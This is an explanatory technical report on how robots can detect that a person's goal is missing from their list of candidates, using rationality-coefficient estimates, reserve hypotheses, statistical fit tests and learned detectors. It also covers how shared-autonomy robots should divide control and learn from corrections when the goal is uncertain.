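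Twelve people then guided a real arm from a cupboard shelf to the table in four situations.

In the first, they had to keep the cup away from the laptop, which the robot could represent. Ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β to the correct weighting, and in the highlighted one, β peaked at 100. With all twelve combined, the robot still found the correct weighting, but β peaked at about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop. A threshold chosen from the highlighted demonstration alone could therefore have raised a false alarm on the combined data.

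In the second case, people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which none of the weightings explained. The belief spread over all of them at low values of β, and adding the other demonstrations moved even more of it to the lowest value, so the alarm would have been correct.

The third situation had the same instruction but a different starting position. Some people's paths now happened to avoid the laptop as well as their bodies. For one of these paths, the robot gave a high β to the weighting based only on the laptop, so it confidently learned the wrong preference. Other people's paths did not avoid the laptop and gave low values of β. Combining all twelve paths gave the laptop weighting some added probability, but with less confidence than when people had meant to avoid the laptop.

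The fourth produced the opposite error. People were asked to keep the cup close to the table, a goal the robot could represent. The mathematically best movement pushes the cup down at once and then slides it just above the surface, but most people lowered it gradually. The robot was unsure after one demonstration, but from all twelve it found the correct weighting with a reasonably high β.

These results support β as a warning sign when a missing feature leads people to move in ways that no combination of the known features would produce. The third situation is more serious because the robot's output looks the same as it does when the robot has succeeded. More demonstrations helped there only because some of them separated the two features. If twelve people had all happened to avoid the laptop, their demonstrations would have made the robot more certain of the wrong preference.

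### A formula for the confidence

For an arm that someone is steering, a grid of β values is not always necessary. Zurek and colleagues start from the approximate likelihood in the previous section, which depends on the excess cost, meaning the extra cost of the person's detour if the goal is hers. As a function of β, the logarithm of that likelihood is (tk/2) · log β − β · excess, plus terms that do not depend on β. Here t is the number of time steps and k is the number of dimensions of an action. The first term favours a high β, because a high β concentrates probability near the best path. The second penalises a high β when the person has strayed from that path. Setting the derivative to zero gives

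β = tk / (2 × excess)

Suppose an arm has moved for ten steps and each action has k = 3 dimensions. If the excess cost for a goal is 5, then β = 30/10 = 3. If the excess cost is 30, then β = 30/60 = 0.5. β is k/2 divided by the average excess cost per step, so taking longer doesn't by itself lower the robot's confidence in a goal. The robot computes β separately for each goal, and if every value is below a threshold, it concludes that the person's goal is missing from its list.

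A perfect movement has no excess cost, which would make β infinite, so Zurek and colleagues add a constant λ to the excess. This corresponds to an exponential prior on β. With λ = 1, a perfect movement in three dimensions has a β of 1.5 after one step and 15 after ten. With a threshold of 3, the robot would raise an alarm at the first step however well the person moved. The threshold and λ therefore have to be chosen together, or the robot has to wait before it starts checking.

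They tested the estimate on a simulated seven-joint arm with data from an expert operator, updating it twice per second. When the operator moved to a known goal, β rose for that goal and stayed low for the other. In the unknown-goal test from the previous section, β stayed so low for both known goals that the robot would have left the operator in full control. β was slightly higher for the nearer goal, the same small advantage that had pushed the belief in that wrong goal to 1. The results were almost identical when the operator poured from a cup, a skill the robot didn't know.

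This is direct evidence that belief and confidence can diverge for the same movement. However, it comes from an expert operating a simulator, and Zurek and colleagues warn that an extremely noisy operator with a known goal could look like someone with a new goal.

The formula also gives old steps as much weight as recent ones. Suppose the operator moves perfectly toward a known goal for 100 steps and then heads elsewhere for ten, adding an excess of 30. The formula gives 330/60 = 5.5 over all 110 steps, but 0.5 over the last ten. A designer who expects goals to change partway could apply the formula only to a recent window of steps.

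### Why the threshold needs calibration

The value of β depends on the units of the cost. If the cost in the example above is a distance in metres, changing to centimetres multiplies the excess by 100, so the two values of β fall from 3 and 0.5 to 0.03 and 0.005. A threshold of 1 separates the good fit from the bad one in metres, but in centimetres it raises an alarm for both. A grid of β values also has to cover a different range if the units change.

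Bobu and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold for demonstrations from a few simulated movements, some that the robot's features can explain and some that they cannot. For corrections, where a person pushes the arm while it works, they used real data. They first derived a separate formula:

β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, and λ is now the weight on the person's effort. If she pushes the arm straight down toward the table, she reduces its distance to the table efficiently, and β is high. If she pushes mostly sideways, a much smaller push would have had the same effect on that distance, so she probably wanted something else, and β is low.

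Another twelve people each made single pushes to change the arm's distance from the table, its distance from their body or the angle of the cup. The experimenters knew what each person had been told to correct, so they could compute β with and without the relevant feature in the robot's model. β was significantly higher with the feature included (p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes gave values near zero, while explained pushes gave a wide range. The experimenters fitted a curve to each group and used Bayes' rule to turn a new value of β into a probability that the robot's features explain the push, so the robot doesn't need a hard cut-off. The choice of λ then doesn't matter, as long as it is the same during calibration and use. They had no automatic way to do this calibration, so someone has to collect and label pushes for each robot and set of features.

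Simulation can replace some of that work. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) simulates movements under many rewards, some that include a given feature and some that ignore it. It records how much the feature varies in each group and uses the two resulting distributions as references for a person's demonstrations. The method looks for known features that the demonstrations leave unclear, so it cannot detect a feature the robot has no way to measure. The quality of the simulated behaviour also limits the quality of the references.

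### Adding "none of these" to the list

A reserve hypothesis is an extra candidate that stands for every goal not on the list. Its simplest version predicts random steps. In the running example, suppose the robot starts with 45% on A, 45% on B and 10% on the reserve, and keeps β at 1 for the two goals. The reserve gives every step a probability of 25%.

| Steps south | A | B | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|
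| 0 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 1 | 60% | 23% | 17% |
| 2 | 63% | 10% | 27% |
| 3 | 57% | 4% | 38% |
| 4 | 45.6% | 1.8% | 52.6% |

Without the reserve, the belief in A was 96% at this point. After two more steps south, the reserve reaches 81%. If the woman had instead taken four steps east toward A, the reserve would have fallen from 10% to about 1%.

The lower the reserve's starting probability, the later the warning comes. If the reserve starts at 1% instead of 10%, the robot needs eight steps south, not four, before the reserve passes one half. A designer can choose the starting value by estimating how often people will want something that isn't on the list.

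The reserve's predictions matter even more. Random steps poorly describe someone walking steadily to a place the robot doesn't know. Suppose the reserve instead predicts that people usually keep going in the same direction. It gives each direction 25% on the first step, then gives 70% to repeating the previous step and 10% to each alternative. After four steps south, the reserve's probability is 96%. But its probability also rises when the woman walks straight to A, from 10% to 17% after four steps east, because it gives repeated steps east a higher probability than A does at β = 1. A reserve with more confident predictions detects a missing goal sooner, but it also takes probability away from the known goals.

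Robot arms add a difficulty because an arm can move at any speed up to some limit, while the walker in the example has only four possible steps. If the reserve spreads its probability evenly over all velocities, doubling the assumed speed limit in three dimensions makes each observed motion eight times less likely under the reserve. After ten steps, that is a factor of about a billion, enough to turn a detector that always fires into one that never does. The designer should fit the reserve to recordings of real movements instead of choosing a convenient range.

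Inferring β is closely related to adding a reserve. At β = 0, every goal predicts random steps, so a low β gives each goal its own version of "none of these". A single reserve takes less computation and is easier to interpret, but a joint belief over goals and β can also represent intermediate cases, such as a person who is heading for A but wandering on the way.

### Testing a candidate against its own predictions

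A statistical test can reject a candidate without an alternative to replace it. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) argues for using such tests when one agent models another. An unlikely action alone does not rule out a hypothesis that gave it nonzero probability. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, describes earlier tests that compare the predicted probability of each action with how often the agent took it over a recent window.

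*Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019) presents a more general test. At each step, the algorithm draws artificial actions from the hypothesis, given the same history as the real agent. It scores the real and artificial sequences in the same way, fits a curve to the artificial sequences' scores and computes a p-value, which measures how unusual the real sequence would be if the hypothesis were true. One of the scores divides the probability of the action taken by the probability of the most likely action, then averages this ratio over all steps.

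A simplified version of the test, using only that score, is easy to apply to the woman walking south. If she were heading for A with β = 1, the ratio for her four steps would average 0.31. The chance of a score that low or lower is 1.4%. For B it is 0.003%. After a fifth step south, the figure for A falls to 0.4%, so a robot using a 1% significance level would reject both goals after five steps. Unlike the reserve, this test needs no description of what a person with an unknown goal would do. But it assumes a particular β, so rejecting A means rejecting the combined claim that she is going to A and is about as consistent as that β implies.

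Albrecht and Ramamoorthy ran 1,000 simulated interactions of 10,000 steps each, half with a correct hypothesis and half with a wrong one. Each agent chose randomly among 2, 10 or 20 actions, with its own changing probabilities. With most combinations of scores, the test made the right decision at close to 100% of time steps. One cycle took under ten milliseconds, even with 20 actions and 100 artificial sequences. A score based only on overall action frequencies did very badly when the hypothesis was wrong, because in the long run all the agents used their actions about equally often.

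They then tried agents that reacted to what the other agent did. The test still accepted correct hypotheses reliably, but it rejected incorrect ones only some of the time. A reactive agent may have responses that its partner never triggers, and if a hypothesis is wrong only about those, no observation contradicts it. Accuracy improved considerably when the partner acted randomly, because this triggered more of the agent's responses.

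The high accuracy over 10,000 steps is little indication of how soon the test would detect a missing goal during a ten-second walk. A robot that tests at the 1% level at every step also has more than a 1% chance of rejecting the right goal at some point in a long task. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy recommend combining p-values with other evidence.

### Learning to recognise unfamiliar behaviour

The remaining approach learns to recognise familiar behaviour without modelling goals. *SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) trains a classifier to tell a user's past interactions with a robot arm from distorted copies of them, which stand in for new behaviour. The classifier's output is high when the user's latest command resembles what she has done before in that position. This requires no cost function or value of β, but it requires recordings, and the distorted copies may not resemble the new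 things people actually do. The paper's analysis also shows that the arm ends up farthest from where the user wants it when her new goal is close to an old one, but not the same.

### Choosing a detector

| Method | Work during use | What the designer must supply | Where it fails most easily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint belief over goal and β | One likelihood for each goal and each β | A range for β and an alarm level | Large sets of goals or weights, where the grid becomes too big |
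| Closed-form β | Best paths for each goal, computed twice per second for the simulated arm | A cost function, λ and a threshold in the cost's units | A change of goal after a long stretch of good fit |
| Reserve hypothesis | One extra likelihood | A starting probability and a prediction for "none of these" | A reserve that predicts too vaguely or too well |
| Goodness-of-fit test | Under 10 ms per cycle in simulation | Scores, a significance level and a fixed model of each goal | Short interactions, and responses the person has had no occasion to show |
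| Learned detector | One pass through a classifier | Recordings of past interactions | New goals close to familiar ones |

The joint belief is the best starting point when a person is walking among a few known places. It takes little computation, it can discount old evidence, and it doesn't require the designer to choose a single β. The closed-form estimate makes more sense for an arm, where summing over possible movements takes a lot of computation, provided someone calibrates the threshold on that arm. A goodness-of-fit test is a useful second check on either, because it doesn't involve guessing what unknown goals look like.

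None of these tests can detect a missing goal while the person's behaviour still fits a known one. If the woman is walking to an unlisted place twenty metres to the east, her first ten steps lead straight to A. They give A a high β and no excess cost, so no test rejects A until she walks past it. The same problem arose with the people whose paths avoided both their own bodies and the laptop. Bobu and colleagues consider this the biggest limitation of their method and expect it to get worse as robots consider more candidates, because a long enough list will contain something that fits almost any single demonstration. Only more varied evidence helps, since a wrong candidate is unlikely to fit the person's behaviour in every situation.

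A robot could try to create that variety itself. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* proposes steering people toward situations where their possible goals call for different next actions, so that one action reveals a lot about the goal. The method plans these situations around goals the robot already knows. A person with an unlisted goal might act in a way that fits none of them, which would show sooner that the list is incomplete. But she might also act in a way that fits one of them, and the robot would then become more confident in the wrong goal.

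## Acting while the person's goal is unknown

A robot that finds a low β for every goal on its list still has to act right away, but it can adjust its behavior without knowing what the person wants. The right adjustment depends on why it was inferring her goal. A robot that predicts where she will walk should expect her in more places and stay clear of them. One that helps her steer should give her more control, and one that learns from her pushes should change its objective less in response to them.

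### Flying near someone who is walking

Fisac and colleagues use the drone's belief about β to map where the person may be. For each value of β, the noisily rational model gives the probability of every possible next step. The drone's software works out where those steps would take her, applies the model again from each of those places, and repeats this as far ahead as the drone needs to plan. This produces one map for each β, and the software averages the maps, weighting each by the probability the drone assigns to that β.

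In the running example, the woman has taken four steps south and the robot's list contains only A and B. Two more steps could take her to nine different places. The table shows how many of these places the robot assigns a probability above 1%, and the probability it assigns to her continuing south. For comparison, the table also includes the case where she took her first four steps east, toward A.

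| Robot's β | Places above 1% after four steps east | Places above 1% after four steps south | Probability of two more steps south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.05 | 9 | 9 | 5.8% |
| Fixed at 10 | 1 | 1 | about 2 in a trillion |
| Inferred | 3 | 9 | 5.5% |

A drone with β fixed at 10 would treat the spot two metres south of her as free, although she is walking straight to it. A drone with β fixed at 0.05 would avoid that mistake, but it would also stay away from all nine places when she is heading straight for A. A drone that infers β is cautious when she walks south but not when she heads straight for A.

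The designer has to choose how much risk the planner may accept. Fisac and colleagues set the limit at a 1% probability of collision. Their planner builds a route from points, each with a time. For each point, it adds up the probability that the person will be inside a rectangle around the drone at that time, and it discards the point if the total is above 1%. The drone can still cross the person's path when she is unlikely to be there. The rectangle is larger than the drone because wind and momentum push a real drone off its planned route. FaSTrack, an earlier planning method, provides the maximum distance the drone can stray.

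The planner calculates the probability of a collision at each moment and uses the highest as the probability for the whole route, so a route can pass the 1% limit even if its total risk is higher. For example, a route with 20 moments at 0.9% each would pass, but the chance of at least one collision would be 16.5% if those risks were independent. The real figure is lower because a person who is out of the way now will probably be out of the way a moment later. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is optimistic, but reply that the drone keeps replanning and can leave a route as soon as the risk rises. Replanning helps less when the drone moves at a quarter of the person's walking speed. The calculated probabilities also depend on the model of the person, so the limit offers little protection when the model has a wrong goal and a high β.

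The researchers tested the method by comparing inferred β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. They used 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with 16 walks in each of three layouts. In each simulated flight, they replayed one walk and measured the flight time and the smallest horizontal distance between the drone and the person. They also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

When people walked straight to a goal on the list, all three versions kept similar distances. The drone with β fixed at 0.05 did about as well as the others, although the researchers had expected it to be slower.

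In the second layout, with the unrecorded coffee spill, the drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance from the person, while the two versions with a fixed β came closer. The drone that inferred β also reached its destination sooner than either of the others.

In the third layout, where the last leg led to the missing goal, all three versions kept similar distances from the person, but inferring β saved several seconds of flight time compared with either fixed value. The evidence that inferring β makes flights safer therefore comes only from the case with the missing obstacle.

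Replayed people also cannot react to the drone. Fisac and colleagues consider this a cautious assumption, because real people tend to avoid collisions, which would make the drone's task easier. But a real person might stop in surprise or step aside into the drone's new route, and recordings made without a drone cannot show how often that happens.

### Giving control back to the person steering

In shared autonomy, Zurek and colleagues set the person's share of the control to

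min(1, 1/β)

where β is the value for the most likely goal. At β = 10 the person has a tenth of the control and the robot has the rest. At β = 2 they have half each, and at any β of 1 or less the person steers alone. The robot takes over gradually while her commands fit a known goal and gives control back when they stop fitting.

Other rules divide control according to the robot's belief about the goal or the distance to it. In the belief rule that Zurek and colleagues examined, a robot with two possible goals gets a 2P − 1 share of control, where P is the probability of the likelier goal, so it has no control when P is 50% and full control when P is 100%. A distance rule gives the person a share of min(1, d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance at which the robot starts to help.

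Two systems from autumn 2026 divide control differently. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* weights the operator's commands by the entropy of the robot's belief about the goal, scaled so that 1 means all goals are equally likely and 0 means the robot is certain. The remaining weight goes to moving toward the likely goals. Fu and colleagues leave the person in full control by default. Once the robot's belief in a goal passes 80%, it gets 10% of the control, but it stops helping altogether if the person's commands point away from all the movements it would make for the goals on its list. They also cap the belief in any goal at 95%.

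To compare these rules, suppose the woman is driving a small robot with a joystick. Her first four commands have moved it four metres south without any help. Its list of goals again contains A and B.

| Rule | Her share of the control for the next command |
|---|---|
| Belief | 7.5% |
| Entropy | 23% |
| Distance, with help starting at 5 m | 100% |
| Confidence, min(1, 1/β) | 100% |
| Agreement test of Fu and colleagues | 100% |

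Under the belief rule, the robot would now move about 17 degrees north of east while she pushed the joystick due south. The confidence rule leaves her in control because β is only 0.84 for A, given the detour of 4.77 metres, and 0.5 for B. Here β comes from the formula in the previous section, without its added constant.

The distance rule gets this case right only because A is far away. In Zurek and colleagues' tests, the best path to an unknown goal passed close to a known one. The distance-based robot took control there and pulled the arm toward the known goal, so the operator had to work against it. The same thing happened when the operator was trying to pour from a cup. The confidence rule avoided this in both tasks, because β stayed low for every known goal. (A later study with ordinary users, which also had them teach the robot the missing tasks, supports this.)

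The confidence rule's cut-off at β = 1 depends on the units of the cost, just as the alarm threshold does. Dividing every cost by ten would raise β for A from 0.84 to 8.4, and the robot would then take 88% of the control. The rule also doesn't account for ambiguity. If two known goals lie side by side straight ahead, her commands fit both, so both have a high β and the robot takes most of the control even though it can only guess which one she wants. A belief rule would limit the robot's help here. A robot should therefore help only when one goal fits the commands well and is clearly more likely than the others.

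Fu and colleagues' agreement test is simple, but it misses many cases. It stops the help only when her commands and the robot's movement are more than 90 degrees apart for every goal. If she were heading for an unlisted place 60 degrees to one side of A, the test would not stop the help, and the robot could still become sure of A. The robot's small share of control limits the damage, since a 10% pull toward A would turn her southward command by only six degrees, which she could easily correct.

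### What the 2026 studies add

A person given full control loses the robot's help, and recent results suggest that this loss can be large. In the study behind the entropy rule, 20 people picked items out of a container with a remote arm, and the robot's list contained all six possible goals. With the study's method, they needed 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two methods that use distance to decide how much to help. They also used the joystick at least 60% less. The arm could start helping early because its confidence in one item reached 90% after 2.6 seconds on average.

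Everyone in that study wanted an item on the list, so it shows the value of early help but not the harm from helping toward a wrong goal. A builder who wants both the speed and some protection against that harm could add the reserve hypothesis from the previous section, but would then need to change the entropy rule. If the robot became 99% sure of "none of these", the entropy would be close to zero and the rule would take control away from the operator, even though the robot would have no goal to move toward. Any probability on "none of these" should instead count toward the operator's share of control.

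*End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* argues mathematically that, under its assumptions, the best amount of help falls as the robot becomes less certain of the goal and rises as obstacles make mistakes more serious. Its method, BRACE, learns to set the amount of help based on the surroundings and the robot's whole belief over the possible goals. Twelve people tested it by steering a cursor to targets. The robot's share of control started at about 28% and rose to 74% as the goal became clearer. With BRACE, people reached the target in 98.3% of trials and took 3.3 seconds, compared with 72.1% and 8.4 seconds without help.

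The proof considers only goals on the list. Its recommendation about obstacles could do harm when the person's goal is missing, because a robot that helps more in a narrow gap would pull hardest toward the wrong goal where the person has the least room to resist. Avoiding collisions doesn't require knowing the goal, so a robot can keep doing that when it stops helping the person toward one. The planner in the remote-arm study, for example, keeps the hand above a minimum height, away from obstacles and within speed limits, whoever is steering.

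Even a correctly inferred goal doesn't guarantee useful help. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* reports tests of an arm whose movements come from a learned model. Before each decision, the system draws four possible movements from the model and checks how much they differ and how jerky they are. Widely scattered or jerky movements suggest that the robot doesn't know how to do the task. The system turns this into a capability score c between 0 and 1 and sets the robot's share to

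1 / (1 + exp(−[5 · (confidence in the goal × c − 0.4) − disagreement]))

where disagreement is 0 if the robot and the person are moving in the same direction and 1 if they are moving in opposite directions. With 95% confidence in the goal and no disagreement, the robot's share is 94% if the rule ignores capability. With a capability score of 0.2 it is 26%.

Twelve people moved and stacked objects with this system and three alternatives, in 192 trials in total. Half the trials used unfamiliar objects.

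| Method | Success overall | Success with unfamiliar objects |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the goal and capability | 92% | 83% |
| No help | 83% | 71% |
| Confidence in the goal only | 44% | 25% |

A fixed half-and-half split succeeded in 10% of trials. The researchers varied the order of the assisted methods, so the comparison among them is sound. But everyone did the unassisted trials first, so practice may explain some of the gain from 83% without help to 92% with it. The more useful finding is that people did much worse with a confident but unskilled robot than with no help.

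Being able to do a task well doesn't help if the person wants a different one. If the robot is 95% confident in a wrong goal and has a capability score of 0.9, the formula gives it 78% of the control even when the person is pushing in exactly the opposite direction. The instructions in the study were all on the robot's list, so the results don't show how people would cope with a robot that pursues a wrong goal because the right one is missing. A robot whose list may be wrong needs a stronger response to disagreement, such as Fu and colleagues' rule of stopping altogether.

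### Learning less from a push

A person who pushes a robot arm while it works changes its path, and a robot that learns from pushes has to decide what she meant. The standard method assumes that she intended every change to the features the robot knows. It updates the feature weights θ by

θ′ = θ − η · ΔΦ

where ΔΦ is the change in the features' totals and η is the step size. Suppose she pushes the arm sideways, away from her body, and this happens to reduce the total for the cup's height by 2. With η = 0.1, the robot raises its cost for height by 0.2 and carries the cup lower from then on. She wanted the arm farther away and said nothing about height.

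In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu and colleagues multiply the update by a number w between 0 and 1, which measures how likely it is that the push was about a known feature. They begin with the probability p that the push was relevant, which they get from its β and the fitted curves described in the previous section. They then compare two explanations of the change in the features:

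w = p · exp(−θ′ · ΔΦ) / [p · exp(−θ′ · ΔΦ) + (1 − p) · C · exp(−λ‖ΔΦ‖²)]

If the push was relevant, the new path should have a low cost under the new weights. If the push was irrelevant, it should change the features only slightly and at random. The constant C makes the probabilities of these random changes add up to one, and λ sets how small the changes should be. Since w depends on the new weights θ′, the robot must solve for both together numerically. When p is 1, w is also 1 and the rule is the standard one, while at a p of 0 the robot learns nothing from the push. With w at 0.1, the sideways push would raise the cost for height by only 0.02.

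The formula relies on the assumption that irrelevant pushes change the known features only slightly, so a large enough change raises w toward 1 even when p is low. A hard sideways shove that swings the cup down a long way could therefore still make the robot learn the wrong thing.

Twelve people tried both rules on a real arm that was carrying a cup from them to a table. In two of the four tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Participants first saw the arm's faulty movement and the movement they should aim for. They had a practice round and two recorded rounds with each rule, in random order, without knowing how the rules worked. In the tasks with a missing feature, the experimenters also asked them to correct any other unwanted changes.

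The main measure was regret, the difference between the features of the desired movement and those of the movement the arm made. The cautious rule had significantly lower regret when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001), but regret did not differ significantly between the two rules when the robot had it (p = 0.9991). In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the cautious rule (p = 0.0046), for example less need to undo their own corrections.

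But the survey found no significant difference in whether the robot did the task as people wanted (p = 0.348) or seemed to understand it (p = 0.46). This makes sense, since a robot without a feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to hold the cup upright under either rule. The cautious rule only stops it from getting other things wrong. The test also favoured the method, because the experimenters chose the features and had fitted the relevance curves to pushes on the same kind of arm.

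### What caution costs

A cautious drone can be left with no acceptable route, because every route may exceed the 1% limit if the predictions spread over the whole room. Fisac and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and getting the task done, and let the designer choose the limit. Their results suggest that caution slows a drone less if it is cautious only when the model fits badly, since in two of the three layouts the drone was faster when it inferred β than with either fixed value. Stopping isn't always safe, because the person may walk into a hovering drone.

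*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) notes that in shared autonomy, too little help means more work for the user, and too much can take away her sense of control. Suppose help toward the right goal would save her 5 seconds and help toward a wrong one would delay her by 10. Helping saves time on average only if the robot's guess is right more than two thirds of the time. After four commands south, the robot's belief in A is 96%, so it would help. If its list also included "none of these" with a starting probability of 10%, its belief in A would be only 46%, and it would not help. After four commands east, it would help with either list.

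Weak help is a reasonable compromise when nobody knows how often the list is wrong. Twelve people tried Fu and colleagues' system. They succeeded about as often and took about as long as with unassisted steering, but spent less time steering. Eleven of them preferred it to the three alternatives. One alternative, CASPER, picks a single goal and then automates the task, and users complained that it "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

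Caution can also make a robot slow to respond. The capability-aware system smooths its guesses over time, which cut the rate of wrong switches between goals from 3.84% to 1.05% but can delay its response when the person changes her mind. A designer can reduce this problem by requiring steady evidence before the robot takes control, but only a second or so of clear disagreement before it gives control back. Taking control a little late usually does less harm than resisting the user.

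Another option is to let users set the robot's share of control, as in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy (2025)*, where they can change it at any point in the task. The arm moves only while they are using the joystick, except when it is already very close to the goal. This protects users when the robot is confident about the wrong goal, but it gives them one more thing to control. In the BRACE study, people who adjusted the help by hand succeeded in 86.8% of trials, compared with 98.3% when the system adjusted it, although all the targets were known to the system.

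Users can correct a wrong guess early only if they know what the robot has guessed. *Legible Shared Autonomy* has the arm show its guess by moving in a way that clearly points to one object, so that the user can adjust her commands. But to show a wrong guess, the arm has to move toward the wrong object. The BRACE interface avoids this by highlighting the inferred target on the screen. It also shows how much the system is helping.

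Ignored corrections are harder to make up for. If the robot leaves its objective unchanged after a push, it will plan the same path next time, and the person will have to push again. One remedy is for the arm to stay on the path she pushed it onto for the rest of that movement, but to keep its objective the same until there is more evidence of what she wanted. She would still have to repeat the push on the next cup, but the robot would not have learned a false preference from the first push.

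## Telling a missing goal from noise, a changed mind or a wrong model of people

A robot that has given control back to the person still has to find out why its candidate goals fit badly, because different causes need different remedies. A low β can result from a clumsy operator heading for a known goal or from a goal that is missing from the list. The clumsy operator needs more help than usual, but if the goal is missing, the robot should stop helping and learn it.

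The table lists six causes and describes how a woman crossing the room would move in each case.

| Cause | What her further movements look like | What separates it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Clumsiness | Her errors go to either side, but on average she gets closer to a listed goal | The errors are different when she repeats the trip |
| An obstacle the robot can't see | She turns toward a listed goal once she is past it | Other people make the same detour, and it stops when someone removes the obstacle |
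| A switch between known goals | She turns and heads straight for another listed goal | Each part of the walk fits a listed goal well |
| A missing feature | She reaches a listed goal by an odd route | The detour moves when the thing she cares about moves, and other people may not make it |
| A missing goal | She walks to an unlisted place and stops | Her paths from different starting points end at the same place |
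| A different way of planning | She makes the same kind of mistake on other trips | Her choice changes when the problem gets easier or she learns more |

Persistence is the easiest clue to use. If the woman chose each step at random from four directions, four in a row would all go the same way one time in 64, and eight in a row one time in 16,384. But a joystick that pulls to the right can also cause regular errors, without any intent on her part. Comparing trips in different directions helps distinguish the two, because the faulty joystick bends each path to the right of its own direction, while paths to a missing goal meet at one spot in the room.

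To detect a switch, the robot can score parts of the walk separately. Suppose the woman takes four steps east toward A and then four steps north toward B. With β at 1, A alone or B alone predicts the eight steps about three times as well as random choice. Using A for the first four steps and B for the last four predicts them about 350 times as well as random choice. Even if the robot allows only a 10% chance of a switch before each step, a switch after the fourth step is about 13 times as probable as A throughout. Splitting a walk of four steps south doesn't help, because no part of it fits A or B.

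If she walks four steps south and then turns east, each step east is about twice as probable under A as under random choice, so A's fit recovers. The detour suggests an obstacle, like the coffee spill in the drone experiment, or a short errand, but it could also come from a missing feature. People differ in whether they mind a cup passing close to their bodies, whereas everyone walks around a spill. If a person moves her chair and her demonstrations then curve around its new position, she probably cares how close the cup comes to her.

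A different way of planning is the hardest cause to recognise. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A person who plans no more than four steps ahead counts only the reward at the bottom, so she goes there. A noisily rational person would take that path only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one. A robot that assumes noisy rationality therefore learns a preference she doesn't have. It could find the mistake by watching her start from a square within four steps of both rewards, where she would choose the one she prefers.

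### When a long list explains too much

The opposite error is to accept a candidate goal that only seems to fit and dismiss the remaining mismatch as noise. Bobu and colleagues warned that a longer list makes this error more likely. A model that allows the person's goal to change can have the same effect, even with a short list.

Suppose the woman's unlisted goal is the middle of the room. On Monday she walks there from ten metres to the west, heading straight towards A. On Tuesday she walks there from ten metres to the south, heading straight towards B. If the robot ignores where she stops, Monday's walk fits A perfectly and Tuesday's fits B. A robot that allows her a new goal each day would therefore detect no problem. A robot that assumes she has the same goal on both days would detect one on Tuesday, because each listed goal implies a detour of 5.9 metres on one of the two days.

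On Wednesday she comes from the north-east corner. That walk includes a detour of about 14 metres whether her goal is A or B, so even the more flexible robot would detect the problem. Allowing for changes of mind is reasonable because people do change their minds, but here it delayed detection by a day. Recording where she stopped would have helped on Monday, when she stopped ten metres short of A.

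### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the cause

In principle, even unlimited observation of a person's behaviour can't identify its cause. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns her wants into actions, and it includes all her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour, or policy, is π = p(R). An observer sees only π and must infer both p and R.

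They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is one line long: take the planner that produces this behaviour whatever the reward is. They also assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further watching cannot help. A woman who always walks south could fit any of these descriptions:

- She wants to reach A and is very bad at getting there.
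- She wants to reach a place to the south and walks there efficiently.
- She wants nothing in particular and would walk south whatever she wanted.
- She enjoys each step south for its own sake.
- She hates each step south and always does what she hates most.

A version of the last case occurs in the noisily rational model. Reversing the sign of β and of every Q value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because the product β · Q stays the same. A robot that considers only positive values of β rules out the reversed explanation by assumption, and no observation could have ruled it out.

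Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the absurd ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The last three descriptions need little more than a record of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also adds very little to the program, so a sensible explanation is about as complex as its opposite.

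They also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify how strongly each bias acts. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results about simplicity depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is very short.

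Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, without further assumptions, the person might have a reward function under which the robot's loss is at least half the largest possible, whatever the robot does. They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, which observation cannot supply. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must already share such assumptions.

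Every method described so far makes such assumptions, so the result doesn't show that goal inference fails. It does mean that a robot's conclusions depend on its model of people, however much data it has. A builder needs to know which errors in that model are harmless.

### Which modelling errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when a robot can still infer the right reward if it is wrong about how the person's reward relates to her behaviour. They do this for three common models of that relationship. The robot finds a reward that would produce her behaviour under its own model. They call the model robust to the error if this reward is always equivalent to the true one.

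They use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires the learned reward to make the same behaviour optimal. The stronger one also requires it to rank all the ways of behaving in the same order, which matters if the robot may be unable to carry out the best one.

| Model the robot assumes | Errors that leave the best behaviour unchanged | Errors that leave the whole ranking unchanged |
|---|---|---|
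| Noisily rational | Any, provided that the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

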